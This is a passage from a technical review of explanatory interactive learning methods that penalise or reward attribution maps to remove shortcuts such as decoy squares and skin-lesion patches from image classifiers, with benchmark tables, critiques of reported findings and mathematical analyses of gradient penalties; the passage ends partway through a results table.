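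Other measures assess plausibility by comparing the map with a mask of the relevant region. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pixels that two regions share by the number in at least one of them. The Dice score divides twice the number of shared pixels by the sum of the two regions' sizes. If a mask and the active part of a map each cover 100 pixels and share 50, IoU is 50/150, or 0.33, and Dice is 100/200, or 0.5. For any single map, each score can be calculated from the other, because Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

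Both require a rule for turning the map into a region. Viviano and colleagues kept as many of the brightest pixels as the expert's mask contained. Dembinsky and colleagues calculated IoU at 101 thresholds and measured the area under the resulting curve, but they relied mainly on importance mass, the share of total attribution that falls inside the mask, which needs no threshold and accounts for brightness. A large mask raises all these scores. If pixels are picked at random, the expected IoU is about 0.33 when the mask covers half the image and about 0.05 when it covers a tenth.

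High overlap means the map looks right to a person. In the experiment with crosses, networks with higher IoU tended to generalise better, but Viviano and colleagues found no such relationship in real chest X-rays. The same difficulty arises in research on language models, where explanations highlight words instead of image regions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares three kinds of highlights. The kind that did best on most measures showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotators and comprehensiveness, one aspect of fidelity.

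### Fidelity by deletion and insertion

WR and IoU are informative about the model only if the map reflects what drives its predictions. Friedrich and colleagues state that they assume it does, but call this an open question. Deletion tests it by removing pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and recording the model's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the score for the original prediction should fall quickly. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels with the highest attribution first, so the score should rise quickly.

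Dembinsky and colleagues used a related measure, the Decaying Degradation Score. It compares removing the most relevant pixels first with removing the least relevant first. The second procedure, run backwards, amounts to insertion. The score is

Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

where n is the number of steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the model still gives its original prediction after i steps of removing the most relevant pixels, and 0 if it does not. Lᵢ is the same for the least relevant pixels. The cubed factor gives most weight to the early steps. When each step removes 5% of the pixels, the first step has a weight of 1 and the eleventh a weight of 0.125.

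Fidelity measures how well an explanation map matches the model's behaviour, not whether the model uses the right evidence. If a network classifies digits by a grey square in the image and the map highlights only that square, deleting the square changes the prediction at once, so the map scores high even though the network relies on the wrong evidence. A successful correction can even lower fidelity if the model's behaviour and its maps change by different amounts.

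The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Filling them with black removes the strokes of a white digit but leaves its black background unchanged, so the test cannot detect that a model uses the gap that separates a 3 from an 8. The test can also miss features that carry redundant evidence. In the two-feature example, the uncorrected model gives each feature a weight of 0.5, and deleting either one leaves an output with the right sign, so neither appears to matter until both are deleted.

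### The standard datasets

DecoyMNIST, the dataset by Ross and colleagues described earlier, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits with grey corner squares. Friedrich and colleagues made the harder DecoyFMNIST by adding the same squares to FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing. The mask covers the square for penalty methods and the digit or garment for the reward method.

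DecoyMNIST scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different versions of the test and different networks. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses a version with squares in all four corners, and in the version by Heo and colleagues the decoy fills half the image. On the original design, an uncorrected network scored 55% in the experiment by Ross and colleagues and 79% in the one by Friedrich and colleagues, so the first had much more room for improvement.

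A planted shortcut makes success easier to measure because the researcher controls it. A program can generate exact masks, and the researcher can remove, randomise or reverse the shortcut without changing the digit. Any change in the model's answers must come from the shortcut. The researcher can also set how well the shortcut predicts the label, as Dembinsky and colleagues did with clothing on photographic backgrounds.

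The grey squares lack much of what makes real shortcuts difficult. They are the only kind of shortcut, appear in every training image, and predict the label perfectly. They are also separate from the digit, so a mask can cover them without hiding anything useful. A real shortcut may lie within the relevant region, and Viviano and colleagues note that a mask of that region then gives no protection. A real shortcut may also have no location, like a difference in colour between two hospitals' scanners.

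The skin-lesion photographs come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half of the non-cancerous images in the version used by Heo and colleagues have a coloured patch beside the lesion, and none of the cancerous ones do. A model can therefore use a patch to rule out cancer, but it must learn something else to classify the images without one. Friedrich and colleagues built two test sets with identical cancerous images, one in which the non-cancerous images have patches and one in which they do not. Their uncorrected network was 93% accurate on the set with patches and 88% accurate on the set without, which they take as a sign that it used the patches. However, Heo and colleagues observe that the photographs with patches show the lesion at a smaller scale, which could also explain the difference if it makes them easier to classify. The images show only Europeans with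 lighter skin, so results may not hold for other skin tones.

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) covers a much wider range of shortcuts, from ordinary photographs. Singla and Feizi started with a network trained to resist small hostile changes to its input, because single units near the output of such a network often respond to recognisable things. They took the five units that contributed most to the prediction for each of 232 classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Five crowdworkers looked at the images that activated each unit most and judged whether it responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 units were spurious, such as a unit that responds to fingers in pictures of a plaster. The dataset uses the units' activation maps as masks for 52,521 images.

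Singla and colleagues extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes, with more than a million masks. Workers who checked the masks' quality confirmed that the maps stayed on the same feature for 96% of the core units but only 87% of the spurious ones. Core masks often missed part of the object, and spurious masks sometimes covered it. The researchers therefore enlarged the core masks for RCS and treated everything outside them as spurious. This means the score measures reliance on context in general, including legitimate evidence such as a flame, which can hide a matchstick but still indicate that one is there. Singla and Feizi also warn that their procedure may miss shortcuts that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender or race. Heo and colleagues used only six of the classes, with about 600 images.

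### Four benchmark tasks

Friedrich and colleagues designed four tasks to compare methods on more than final accuracy. In the first, called revision, they train a network with the correction from the start, using a correct mask for every training image. They then measure its accuracy on the shortcut-free test set and its WR under three explainers.

The second task changes the quality of the feedback. An incomplete mask covers only half of the correct region, as a mask drawn in a hurry might. An arbitrary mask is a rectangle of 5 by 3 pixels in the middle of the top or bottom rows of the image, away from the digit and the corners. The researchers compare accuracy after each kind of feedback with the accuracy of an uncorrected network.

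Arbitrary feedback is a sanity check because it contains no information about the shortcut. If accuracy on the shortcut-free test set still rises, the gain cannot come from what the person marked. The extra term may be improving the network more generally, for example by making its output smoother, and this could also explain much of the gain from correct feedback. CDEP failed this check on DecoyMNIST, where arbitrary masks raised accuracy almost as much as correct ones. If accuracy instead falls sharply, a few careless masks could ruin the model.

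The check is not equally fair to all methods. Given the rectangle, a penalty method discourages the network from using a blank strip, which does no harm. HINT treats marked pixels as the right reason, so the same rectangle trains the network to rely only on the blank strip. On DecoyFMNIST the strip may not be blank, since many garments reach the top or bottom edge of the image. Friedrich and colleagues also tested an empty mask. For RRR this makes the explanation loss exactly zero, so any difference from the uncorrected network is random variation between runs. In their formula for HINT, however, an empty mask penalises attribution everywhere.

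The third task, interaction efficiency, measures how much feedback a method needs. Before training, a program picks a random subset of the masks, and the researchers plot test accuracy against the size of the subset. The number of masks approximates a person's effort but doesn't account for how long each one takes to draw. The task also doesn't test how cases are chosen, though a person or a selection strategy might choose better ones than random selection does.

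In the fourth task, a network first trains for 50 passes over the data without any correction and learns to rely on the squares. The researchers then switch on the explanation loss or add the counterexamples, and track test accuracy as training continues. In practice, too, people usually discover a shortcut after a model has been trained, when retraining it from scratch may be too expensive. A method that prevents a new network from learning a shortcut may still fail to remove one it has already learned.

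## A benchmark comparison of six methods

In 2022, Friedrich and colleagues published the first broad comparison of the six methods. For the digits in DecoyMNIST and the clothing in DecoyFMNIST, they trained small image classifiers with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. For the ISIC skin photographs, they used VGG16, a much larger convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. In the main experiment, each network trained for 50 passes over the data. All scores are averages over five runs.

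### Accuracy

The table gives accuracy (%) on test images where the shortcut is random (digits and clothing) or absent (skin photographs).

| Training | DecoyMNIST | DecoyFMNIST | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On images without squares | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |
| Uncorrected | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
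| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| CE | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

On the digits, the squares lowered the uncorrected network's test accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and every method recovered at least 17.7 of them. The methods differed much more on the clothing, where the drop was 31 points. RRR recovered all of it, RBR and CE about 95%, RRR-G two thirds, CDEP 60%, and HINT none. RRR-G and CDEP stayed 10 and 12 points below the network trained without squares, so Friedrich and colleagues overstate these two methods' results when they write that all methods except HINT recover the test accuracy on this dataset.

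RRR-G and CDEP probably fell short because the penalty also kept their networks from learning the clothes properly, rather than because the networks still used the squares. Both reached only about 90% on the training images, where the squares reveal the label and the uncorrected network scored 99.5%. A network that relied on the squares would have done better. For RRR-G, the cause may be GradCAM's coarse maps, in which attribution from a sleeve near the corner can spill into the marked square, so that the penalty acts on the sleeve. Digits would suffer less because they sit in the middle of the image. No experiment in the comparison tests this explanation.

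HINT failed in a different way. Its network scored 99.0% in training and 58.2% in testing, almost exactly like the uncorrected one. Friedrich and colleagues assume that rewarding the right region is not enough to overcome the shortcut, but they did not test that either. The correction may also have been too weak to change anything. After searching for the best correction strength, λ, they chose 1,000 for HINT on the digits but 0.1 on the clothing. They report that larger values made the GradCAM-based methods unstable.

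On the skin photographs no method beat the uncorrected network, and RBR lost 8 points. Four of the six methods also widened the gap between accuracy on photographs with patches and accuracy on those without, which should have narrowed if the network had learned to ignore the patches. The gap was 4.6 points for the uncorrected network, 3.9 with RRR-G, 4.4 with CDEP, 5.1 with both HINT and CE, 6.1 with RRR and 14.2 with RBR. The photographs with patches may be easier for other reasons, but those reasons are the same for every network in the comparison.

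Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the methods may work less well as data become more complex. They also suspected that the skin photographs contained further shortcuts, such as dark image corners, and left them out of the remaining tasks. They tested neither explanation, and either could be right. They write in their abstract that all methods improved the models' accuracy and explainability, but accuracy improved with all six methods only on the digits. It improved with five on the clothing and with none on the skin photographs.

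### Wrong-reason scores

Each cell below gives the wrong-reason score (WR, in %) under input gradients, GradCAM and LIME, in that order. Lower is better.

| Training | DecoyMNIST | DecoyFMNIST | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 23.1 / 38.7 / 59.8 | 25.0 / 34.8 / 57.6 | 33.2 / 35.2 / 63.6 |
| RRR | 0.0 / 13.3 / 32.1 | 0.0 / 24.2 / 27.4 | 16.6 / 27.4 / 58.9 |
| RRR-G | 11.9 / 1.5 / 33.3 | 2.1 / 4.6 / 38.1 | 11.9 / 0.9 / 34.7 |
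| RBR | 2.0 / 15.2 / 37.7 | 6.0 / 16.0 / 34.9 | 17.2 / 28.5 / 58.0 |
| CDEP | 15.0 / 27.8 / 37.9 | 15.9 / 39.1 / 40.2 | 25.5 / 5.4 / 67.4 |
| HINT | 11.9 / 46.8 / 53.8 | 29.4 / 27.8 / 51.4 | 31.1 / 22.0 / 60.9 |
| CE | 7.3 / 14.7 / 36.9 | 8.1 / 24.4 / 31.1 | 32.7 / 36.6 / 61.5 |

After correction, 49 of the 54 WR scores fell and five rose, although Friedrich and colleagues state that correction reduces WR for all methods on all datasets. HINT's score rose from 38.7 to 46.8 on the digits under GradCAM, and from 25.0 to 29.4 on the clothing under input gradients. CDEP's rose on the clothing under GradCAM and on the skin photographs under LIME, and CE's rose slightly on the skin photographs under GradCAM.

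HINT's GradCAM score of 46.8 is the oddest of these results. HINT trains on GradCAM maps, so its score should have improved most on GradCAM, and its accuracy on the same digits rose by 17.7 points. Friedrich and colleagues did not expect low scores from a reward method, but their version of HINT also penalises attribution on the squares, so the rise in its score remains unexplained.

Another HINT score is uncertain. For the digits under input gradients, the score is 11.9 in the comparison but 21.9 in the 2023 follow-up paper, with the same standard deviation. One figure is probably a misprint. The uncorrected network scored 23.1, so HINT either roughly halved the score or hardly changed it, depending on which figure is correct.

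Lower WR scores did not go with higher accuracy. On the clothing images, RRR-G had a much lower WR than RRR under GradCAM (4.6 against 24.2), but its network was 11 points less accurate. On the skin photographs, RRR-G cut WR under GradCAM from 35.2 to 0.9 without changing accuracy.

Friedrich and colleagues also looked at 200 randomly chosen maps for each pairing of method and explainer. Different explainers sometimes highlighted opposite regions for the same corrected network. On the skin photographs, HINT's maps highlighted the lesion more reliably than RRR's, although neither network classified lesions better than the uncorrected one.

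### Arbitrary and incomplete feedback

The next table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the uncorrected network. Arbitrary masks mark a small strip unrelated to the square, and half masks cover half of the correct region.

| Method | Digits, arbitrary | Digits, half | Digits, correct | Clothing, arbitrary | Clothing, half | Clothing, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
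| RRR | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| RRR-G | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| RBR | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
| HINT | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
| CE | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

With CDEP, a meaningless mask helped almost as much as a correct one on the digits, and two thirds as much on the clothing. Friedrich and colleagues presume that CDEP improves accuracy whatever the feedback, and they question its reliability. An empty mask also raised CDEP's accuracy, by 3.5 points on the digits and 6.0 on the clothing. They count this as a second failure, but both gains are smaller than the spread they report (4.5 and 8.7) and may be due to chance. CDEP therefore seems to need a marked region, though it seems to matter little which region is marked.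 Friedrich and colleagues left the cause to future research. One possible cause is that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so a penalty on one blank strip, multiplied by a λ of 1,000,000, could also change how the network responds to the corners.

For RBR, Friedrich and colleagues presume that arbitrary feedback made training collapse, so that the network ended up guessing. Their reported averages and spreads support this. Accuracy on the digits dropped by an average of 22.1 points, with a spread of 39.6. Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, and the figures fit almost exactly if two of the five runs fell to 10% while the other three reached 88%. On the clothing, they fit if four of the five runs collapsed. RBR with a bad mask is therefore better described as unpredictable than as losing 22 points. HINT's average changes are small, but its runs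 also differ widely, with spreads of 9.0 and 18.2.

The results only partly support Friedrich and colleagues' conclusion that incomplete feedback, in the form of half masks, works nearly as well as correct masks for every method except CE. Half masks worked nearly as well for RRR, RBR, CDEP and HINT on the digits, but only for CDEP on the clothing. RRR-G kept half of its gain on the digits and 61% on the clothing, where RRR kept 78% and RBR 55%.

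CE was affected most, keeping a third of its gain on the digits and an eighth on the clothing. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to the training set, where the original images still contain the whole square and the altered copies still contain half of it. They did not test this separately, but it follows from how the method works. The remaining half has the original shade, so the shade still predicts the label in every training image.

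On the digits, RRR kept nearly its full gain when the penalty covered only half of the square, although by the same reasoning the network should have been free to use the other half. The convolutional filters may again be responsible. They slide over both halves, so the network cannot easily respond to one without responding to the other.

In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) tested R4, their stricter version of RRR, with masks damaged in four ways. R4 keeps the gradients small even when the marked pixels change slightly. Shrinking the masks did very little harm. Enlarging them did the most, because the penalty then also suppresses features the network needs. Moving the masks also did harm, especially when they were large. With such a penalty, marking too little is therefore safer than marking too much, but the reverse is true with counterexamples.

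HINT showed the opposite pattern on the clothing dataset. With the same λ, half masks raised its accuracy by 21 points and correct masks had no effect. Friedrich and colleagues do not discuss this result, which counts against their view that rewards are too weak for this dataset. One possible explanation is that a garment can fill most of the image, so a correct mask leaves little area for the penalty part of their formula to act on, while a half mask leaves more. Varying the mask size would test this.

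### Few corrections and late corrections

Friedrich and colleagues tested the methods with masks for only some of the 60,000 training images. Accuracy rose with the number of masks for all methods, and masks for a tiny fraction of the images were enough for most of the gain. RRR needed a few dozen masks and CE considerably more.

They did not investigate why CE needs more corrections, but the reason may be that fifty corrections add only fifty images to 60,000, less than 0.1% of the data, while λ multiplies the weight of each mask in RRR. The comparison used one copy per correction, and using more might narrow the gap to RRR without extra work for the person.

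Ghitu and colleagues attribute much of their networks' success with few masks to weight decay, a common addition to the loss that keeps a network's parameters small. On DecoyMNIST, the accuracy of RRR and similar methods hardly changed with the share of images that had masks, but it changed a great deal with the amount of weight decay. When the researchers reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of masks, RRR's worst-group accuracy fell quickly as masks became scarce.

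This cannot fully explain the results of the 2022 comparison, in which RRR with an empty mask gained only 1.0 point on the digits, with a spread of 2.8. The other training settings therefore did not remove the shortcut by themselves, but they could still have made a few masks more effective than they would be in another network.

Friedrich and colleagues report that, on both datasets, RRR, RRR-G, HINT and CE recovered the test accuracy when they switched the correction on only after ordinary training, but CDEP and RBR did not. They don't discuss how HINT could succeed late on the clothing dataset when it had failed there from the start. With RRR, accuracy fell sharply after the switch before it rose again. They think RRR most likely needs more tuning to avoid the fall, assume the same of RBR, and give no specific reason for CDEP's failure.

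They did not test the tuning explanation, but it is plausible because they also found that training ran into difficulties whenever the prediction loss and the explanation loss differed greatly in size. They differ greatly just after the switch. The network already classifies almost every training image correctly, so its prediction loss is close to zero, but its explanation loss is large because it relies on the squares. The first updates then reduce almost only the explanation loss, at the expense of accuracy. Raising λ gradually would be a simple test. Until someone runs it, the failure of CDEP and RBR could be due to the methods or to their settings.

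Friedrich and colleagues hypothesized that no single method is best at everything. On the two datasets with grey squares, RRR came close to being so. It matched the network trained without squares, tolerated meaningless masks, kept most of its gain with half masks, needed few corrections and worked when switched on late. It was also the least sensitive to λ. Its drawbacks were that training took five times as long and that GradCAM and LIME maps still highlighted the square. RRR's advantages did not carry over to the skin photographs, where it did no better than the other methods.

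### Overfitting to the explainer

Each attribution penalty lowered WR most under the explainer used in its training, or a closely related one. RRR brought the score to zero under input gradients, and RRR-G brought it almost to zero under GradCAM. Scores under the other explainers fell less. Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the explainer and consider it expected, since training optimises exactly that explanation.

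In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023), Friedrich and colleagues tested whether training on several explainers at once helps. They summed the explanation losses, each with its own λ, and kept the same small network, two datasets with grey squares and five runs. They also scored the maps with Integrated Gradients, an explainer that adds up input gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The table shows part of their results on the digits, with WR in the first four rows.

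| Measure (%) | Uncorrected | RRR | RRR-G | RBR | RRR + RRR-G | RRR + RRR-G + RBR | RRR + HINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 17.8 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| GradCAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 15.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 37.7 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| Test accuracy | 78.9 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 94.4 |

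RRR also scored zero under Integrated Gradients, which is built from the same derivatives, but not under GradCAM or LIME. Combining methods lowered most scores. Adding RRR-G to RRR cut the GradCAM score from 13.3 to 3.1. Some scores also fell under explainers that neither method had trained on. For example, RRR and RBR together scored slightly lower under GradCAM and LIME than either did alone.

Under LIME, scores varied little across the 16 combinations that Friedrich and colleagues tested on the digits, ending between 27.3% and 33.1%. They interpret high scores under other explainers as a sign that the corrected models still rely on wrong reasons, though they add that the remaining scores also cast doubt on the explainers. For RRR, the accuracy figures give more support to doubting the explainers. Its network classified digits with random squares as well as a network of the same design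 classified plain digits, so the squares can hardly have misled it.

LIME works with whole patches and random samples, so it may give a score of around 30% for any network on these images. The WR of a network trained without squares would test this, but neither paper reports it. Without that figure, it is unclear how much of the 32.1% is a remnant of the shortcut.

The combinations improved accuracy much less. On the clothing images, the best one (RRR with RBR) reached 89.5%, against 89.4% for RRR alone. Weak methods improved when combined with strong ones. HINT rose from 58.2% to 89.4% with RRR and to 87.3% with CE, and RRR-G rose from 78.6% to 86.9% with RRR. But in each case the stronger method did as well or slightly better alone.

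On the digits, some combinations lowered accuracy. Adding HINT to RRR reduced it from 98.8% to 94.4%, although the pair had one of the lowest LIME scores. Friedrich and colleagues single out RRR-G with HINT as a promising pair, because the two methods train on the same explainer and still improved the maps under the others. Under input gradients, the pair scored 1.0%, which improved on the 11.9% for RRR-G alone, but its accuracy was 94.6%, below both RRR-G (97.4%) and HINT (96.6%).

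The first paper had suggested that pairing counterexamples with a penalty could make up for CE's weakness with incomplete masks. The follow-up used correct masks, so it did not test this. It found no clear pattern in the maps, and on the digits the pairs were no more accurate than the better of their two methods alone. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* combined CE and RRR on photographs of people. The combination usually moved the maps towards the person, while accuracy ranged from 62.9% to 74.9%, compared with 74.6% without correction.

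Later work found the same overfitting in larger networks. Dembinsky and colleagues penalised or aligned input gradients during training, then scored the maps produced by six explainers. The share of attribution on the object rose similarly under input gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies of an image. The gains were weaker and less consistent under LIME, occlusion (hiding one part of the image at a time) and SHAP, which estimates each part's contribution by comparing many combinations of parts. The first three explainers all use derivatives. The other three measure how the model's output changes when its input changes, which is closer to a test of behaviour, so their weaker gains are a reason for caution about the gains under the first three.

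Even a single explainer can require more than one kind of feedback. *Right on Time* (2024) applied an explanation penalty to models of time series, such as sensor readings. Marking irrelevant moments was not enough to make the models rely on the right features, so the method also lets people mark irrelevant frequencies. For instance, people can mark a hum by its frequency when it runs through a whole recording and so can't be isolated by marking moments.

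### Partial replications from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have repeated parts of the comparison with other networks and methods. Ghitu and colleagues re-ran RRR on the digits with a fully connected network that had one hidden layer of 512 units. RRR raised average accuracy from 63.9% to 92.2% and worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 85.4%. This confirms that RRR helps a great deal against grey squares, but not that it repairs the network completely, because the strongest version of R4 reached 97.0% with the same network. Earlier, Heo and colleagues tested a version of the digits with a much larger decoy and got results that conflict with the 2022 comparison.

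Ghitu and colleagues also added small coloured patches to low-resolution images of skin lesions, where a patch's colour gave away the diagnosis in training. RRR raised average accuracy from 50.3% to 68.4%, and R4 raised it to 78.2%. The patches were the same kind of shortcut as the grey square but were harder to remove on this harder task, as the move from digits to clothing had also indicated.

Ghitu and colleagues got a mixed result for RRR on the ISIC photographs with natural patches. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 51.7% to 63.0%, but average accuracy over the groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. This does not contradict the 2022 comparison, which used a pretrained VGG16 and measured plain accuracy, whereas Ghitu and colleagues trained a small network from scratch. A possible reason for the drop in average accuracy is that, after training with RRR, the input gradients were unusually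 stable over the whole image, including the lesion. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the network had become insensitive to the useful regions as well as the marked ones. Two versions of R4 raised accuracy on the worst group above 70% without lowering the average, so penalising gradients does not necessarily reduce average accuracy.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several other methods for correcting trained classifiers. One of them, RR-ClArC, resembles RRR but penalises the network's sensitivity to an internal direction that represents the shortcut. It usually came second, behind counterfactual knowledge distillation.

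In one of the study's experiments, an automatic procedure labelled which images contained the shortcut, and some of the labels were wrong. RR-ClArC still produced a well-corrected model, but it ranked twelfth among the 20 candidates with the best validation scores, so choosing the top candidate would have missed it. In the 2022 comparison, Friedrich and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing λ on the shortcut-free test set.

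## Mathematical analyses of when a local correction holds everywhere

A network can avoid a gradient penalty and still use a shortcut. The earlier network did so because its output was flat around each of the ten grey shades. A function of one variable illustrates this numerically.

Suppose the shortcut x₂ is 0 in every training example of class −1 and 1 in every example of class +1, and the model computes

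f(x₂) = tanh(10(x₂ − 0.5))

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. The output is −0.9999 at x₂ = 0 and 0.9999 at x₂ = 1, so the model classifies every training example correctly using only the shortcut. Its gradient at both values is about 0.002, so the squared-gradient penalty is about 0.000003, and even a λ of 1,000 would add only 0.003 to the loss. The penalty is this small even though changing x₂ from 0 to 1 flips the answer, because the output changes almost entirely around x₂ = 0.5, where the slope reaches 10 and there are no training examples.

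The penalty can even push training in the wrong direction. Suppose an adjustable steepness k replaces the 10. When k is below about 1.5, the penalty shrinks it towards zero, as intended. Above about 1.5, the penalty falls as k grows, so training makes the step steeper and the shortcut stays. This does not always happen in practice. In the benchmark by Friedrich and colleagues, RRR worked even when they switched it on after the network had learned the shortcut.

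RRR's use of log probabilities prevents one version of the problem. If the levelling-off came from the final conversion of scores into probabilities, the gradient of the log probabilities would be about 20 at both training values, and the penalty would be large. The problem remains if the levelling-off happens in a hidden layer. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Two of them are enough to make the gradient exactly zero at both training values:

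f(x₂) = −1 + 4·max(0, x₂ − 0.25) − 4·max(0, x₂ − 0.75)

This output stays at −1 up to x₂ = 0.25, climbs to +1, and is flat again from 0.75.

### Why gradient penalties need smooth functions

Such functions are impossible if the slope cannot change quickly. If the gradient is zero at two training values a distance d apart, and the slope changes at a rate of at most H, the outputs at those values can differ by at most Hd²/4. In the example, d is 1 and the output changes from −1 to +1, so H must be at least 8. If training keeps H below 8, a model with zero gradient at both values cannot produce this change using x₂.

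Weight decay limits H indirectly, but it acts on the whole network, so it also weakens the response to features the network should use.

Heo and colleagues analysed this trade-off in 2023 for a Gaussian process, a statistical model that starts with a probability distribution over functions and updates it to fit the data. Their model has two inputs, the second of which is the shortcut. Each input has a length scale, and a long one means that the functions vary slowly along that input. The inverse squares of both length scales follow the same Gamma distribution, whose average is α/β. Heo and colleagues also require the gradient with respect to x₂ to be zero at every training point, as if RRR had worked perfectly there. Their Theorem 1 is

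f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ (2δα/β) · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

where Θ stands for a quantity of the same order as the expression in brackets. The important part is the factor in front. The minimum change in the output grows with the change δ in the shortcut, and making it small for a given δ requires a small α/β. That means long length scales, and so a function that varies slowly along the true feature as well as the shortcut. Giving each input its own distribution would avoid this, but as Heo and colleagues point out, developers of deep networks can usually control only overall smoothness.

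Theorem 1 is a lower bound, so it can suggest that smoothness is necessary but not that it is sufficient. The proof also has gaps. It multiplies inequalities by coefficients fitted to the data, which is valid only if those coefficients are nonnegative, an assumption missing from the theorem. It also averages over the length scales as if the coefficients did not depend on them, but they do. The theorem is better evidence for how the problem scales than for the exact bound.

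Heo and colleagues also analyse networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Even if the gradients for the shortcut are zero at a training example, changing the shortcut can still change the output by an amount proportional to the size of the change times the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay penalises. This happens because a ReLU unit that is off at the training example contributes nothing to the gradient there, but may switch on when the shortcut changes. Both units in the example above switch on as x₂ rises from 0 to 1.

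Heo and colleagues also trained a small network on points in a plane, where the vertical coordinate was irrelevant and the ideal boundary between classes was a pair of vertical lines. With RRR and no weight decay, the boundary was almost vertical near the training points but curved elsewhere. Adding strong weight decay made the boundary straight.

### Training on changes to the marked region

Heo and colleagues propose training the network directly on changed inputs. They add a second prediction loss, computed after changing the values of the marked pixels, each by at most κ. As with counterexamples, the label stays the same, but the change is chosen to cause the largest error.

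In the tanh example, a κ of 0.3 lets x₂ rise to 0.3 in one class and fall to 0.7 in the other. The outputs at those values are still −0.96 and +0.96, so training has almost nothing to correct. If κ exceeds 0.5, the same x₂ can occur in both classes, so no function of x₂ alone can fit both.

Theorem 2 uses the same Gaussian process. It calls an input covered if the trained model's loss there is below a small threshold. C is the largest distance, measured along the shortcut, from any possible input to the nearest covered one. The bound is

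|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C(α/β) · δmax · fmax

where δmax is the largest distance along the shortcut from any input to the nearest training point, and fmax is the largest output. The smoothness term α/β appears here too, but reducing C also lowers the bound, without flattening the whole function. The proof treats the output at covered inputs as exactly right, although the loss there is only small. The theorem also does not show that any particular training method achieves a small C.

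Finding the most damaging change exactly is too hard in a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations:

- Avg-Ex adds random noise to the marked pixels and averages the loss over several samples.
- PGD-Ex searches for a damaging change in seven steps, each of which moves the marked pixels in a direction that raises the loss. It may miss the worst one.
- IBP-Ex computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, that contains all values the permitted changes could produce. It then trains on the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others.

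For a linear model, the output range that IBP-Ex computes is exact. If x₂ can move by κ, the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can fall by κ|w₂|, so training reduces |w₂|. In deeper networks the computed ranges become much wider than the true ones, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for small networks. On the skin photographs, training with IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.3 times for RRR and 4.9 times for PGD-Ex.

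These methods become weaker as the number of irrelevant features grows, which Proposition 1 shows for random noise and a linear model. Suppose D irrelevant features all equal the label y, and one relevant feature equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. After training with noise of variance 1 added to the irrelevant features, the relevant feature has a weight of K/(K + D), and the irrelevant features share the remaining weight. With K = 10, the relevant feature's weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature, 0.38 for 16, and less than 0.01 for 1,176, the number of values in half of a 28-by-28 colour image. The added noise averages out over many features, so the model can still predict the label from them. Stronger noise can compensate, since a variance of σ² replaces D with D/σ² in the formula.

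### Experiments with perturbations and penalties

Heo and colleagues made DecoyMNIST harder by placing each digit beside a coloured decoy that fills half the image, with the sides chosen at random. In the training images the decoy's colour indicates the correct label, but in the test images it is always the colour of a wrong class. The network for this task had three fully connected layers. Small convolutional networks classified skin lesions and photographs of healthy and diseased plant leaves, and a pretrained ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network, classified the photographs from Salient ImageNet. The leaf test images had their backgrounds replaced with an average colour, because earlier work had found that networks relied on the background.

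The table shows average accuracy, worst-group accuracy (by class for digits and leaves) and relative core sensitivity (RCS, here on a scale up to 100).

| Training | Digits, average | Digits, worst | Leaves, worst | Skin, worst | Salient ImageNet, RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 15.1 | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 47.9 |
| RRR | 72.5 | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| CDEP | 14.5 | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | – |
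| Avg-Ex | 29.5 | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | – |
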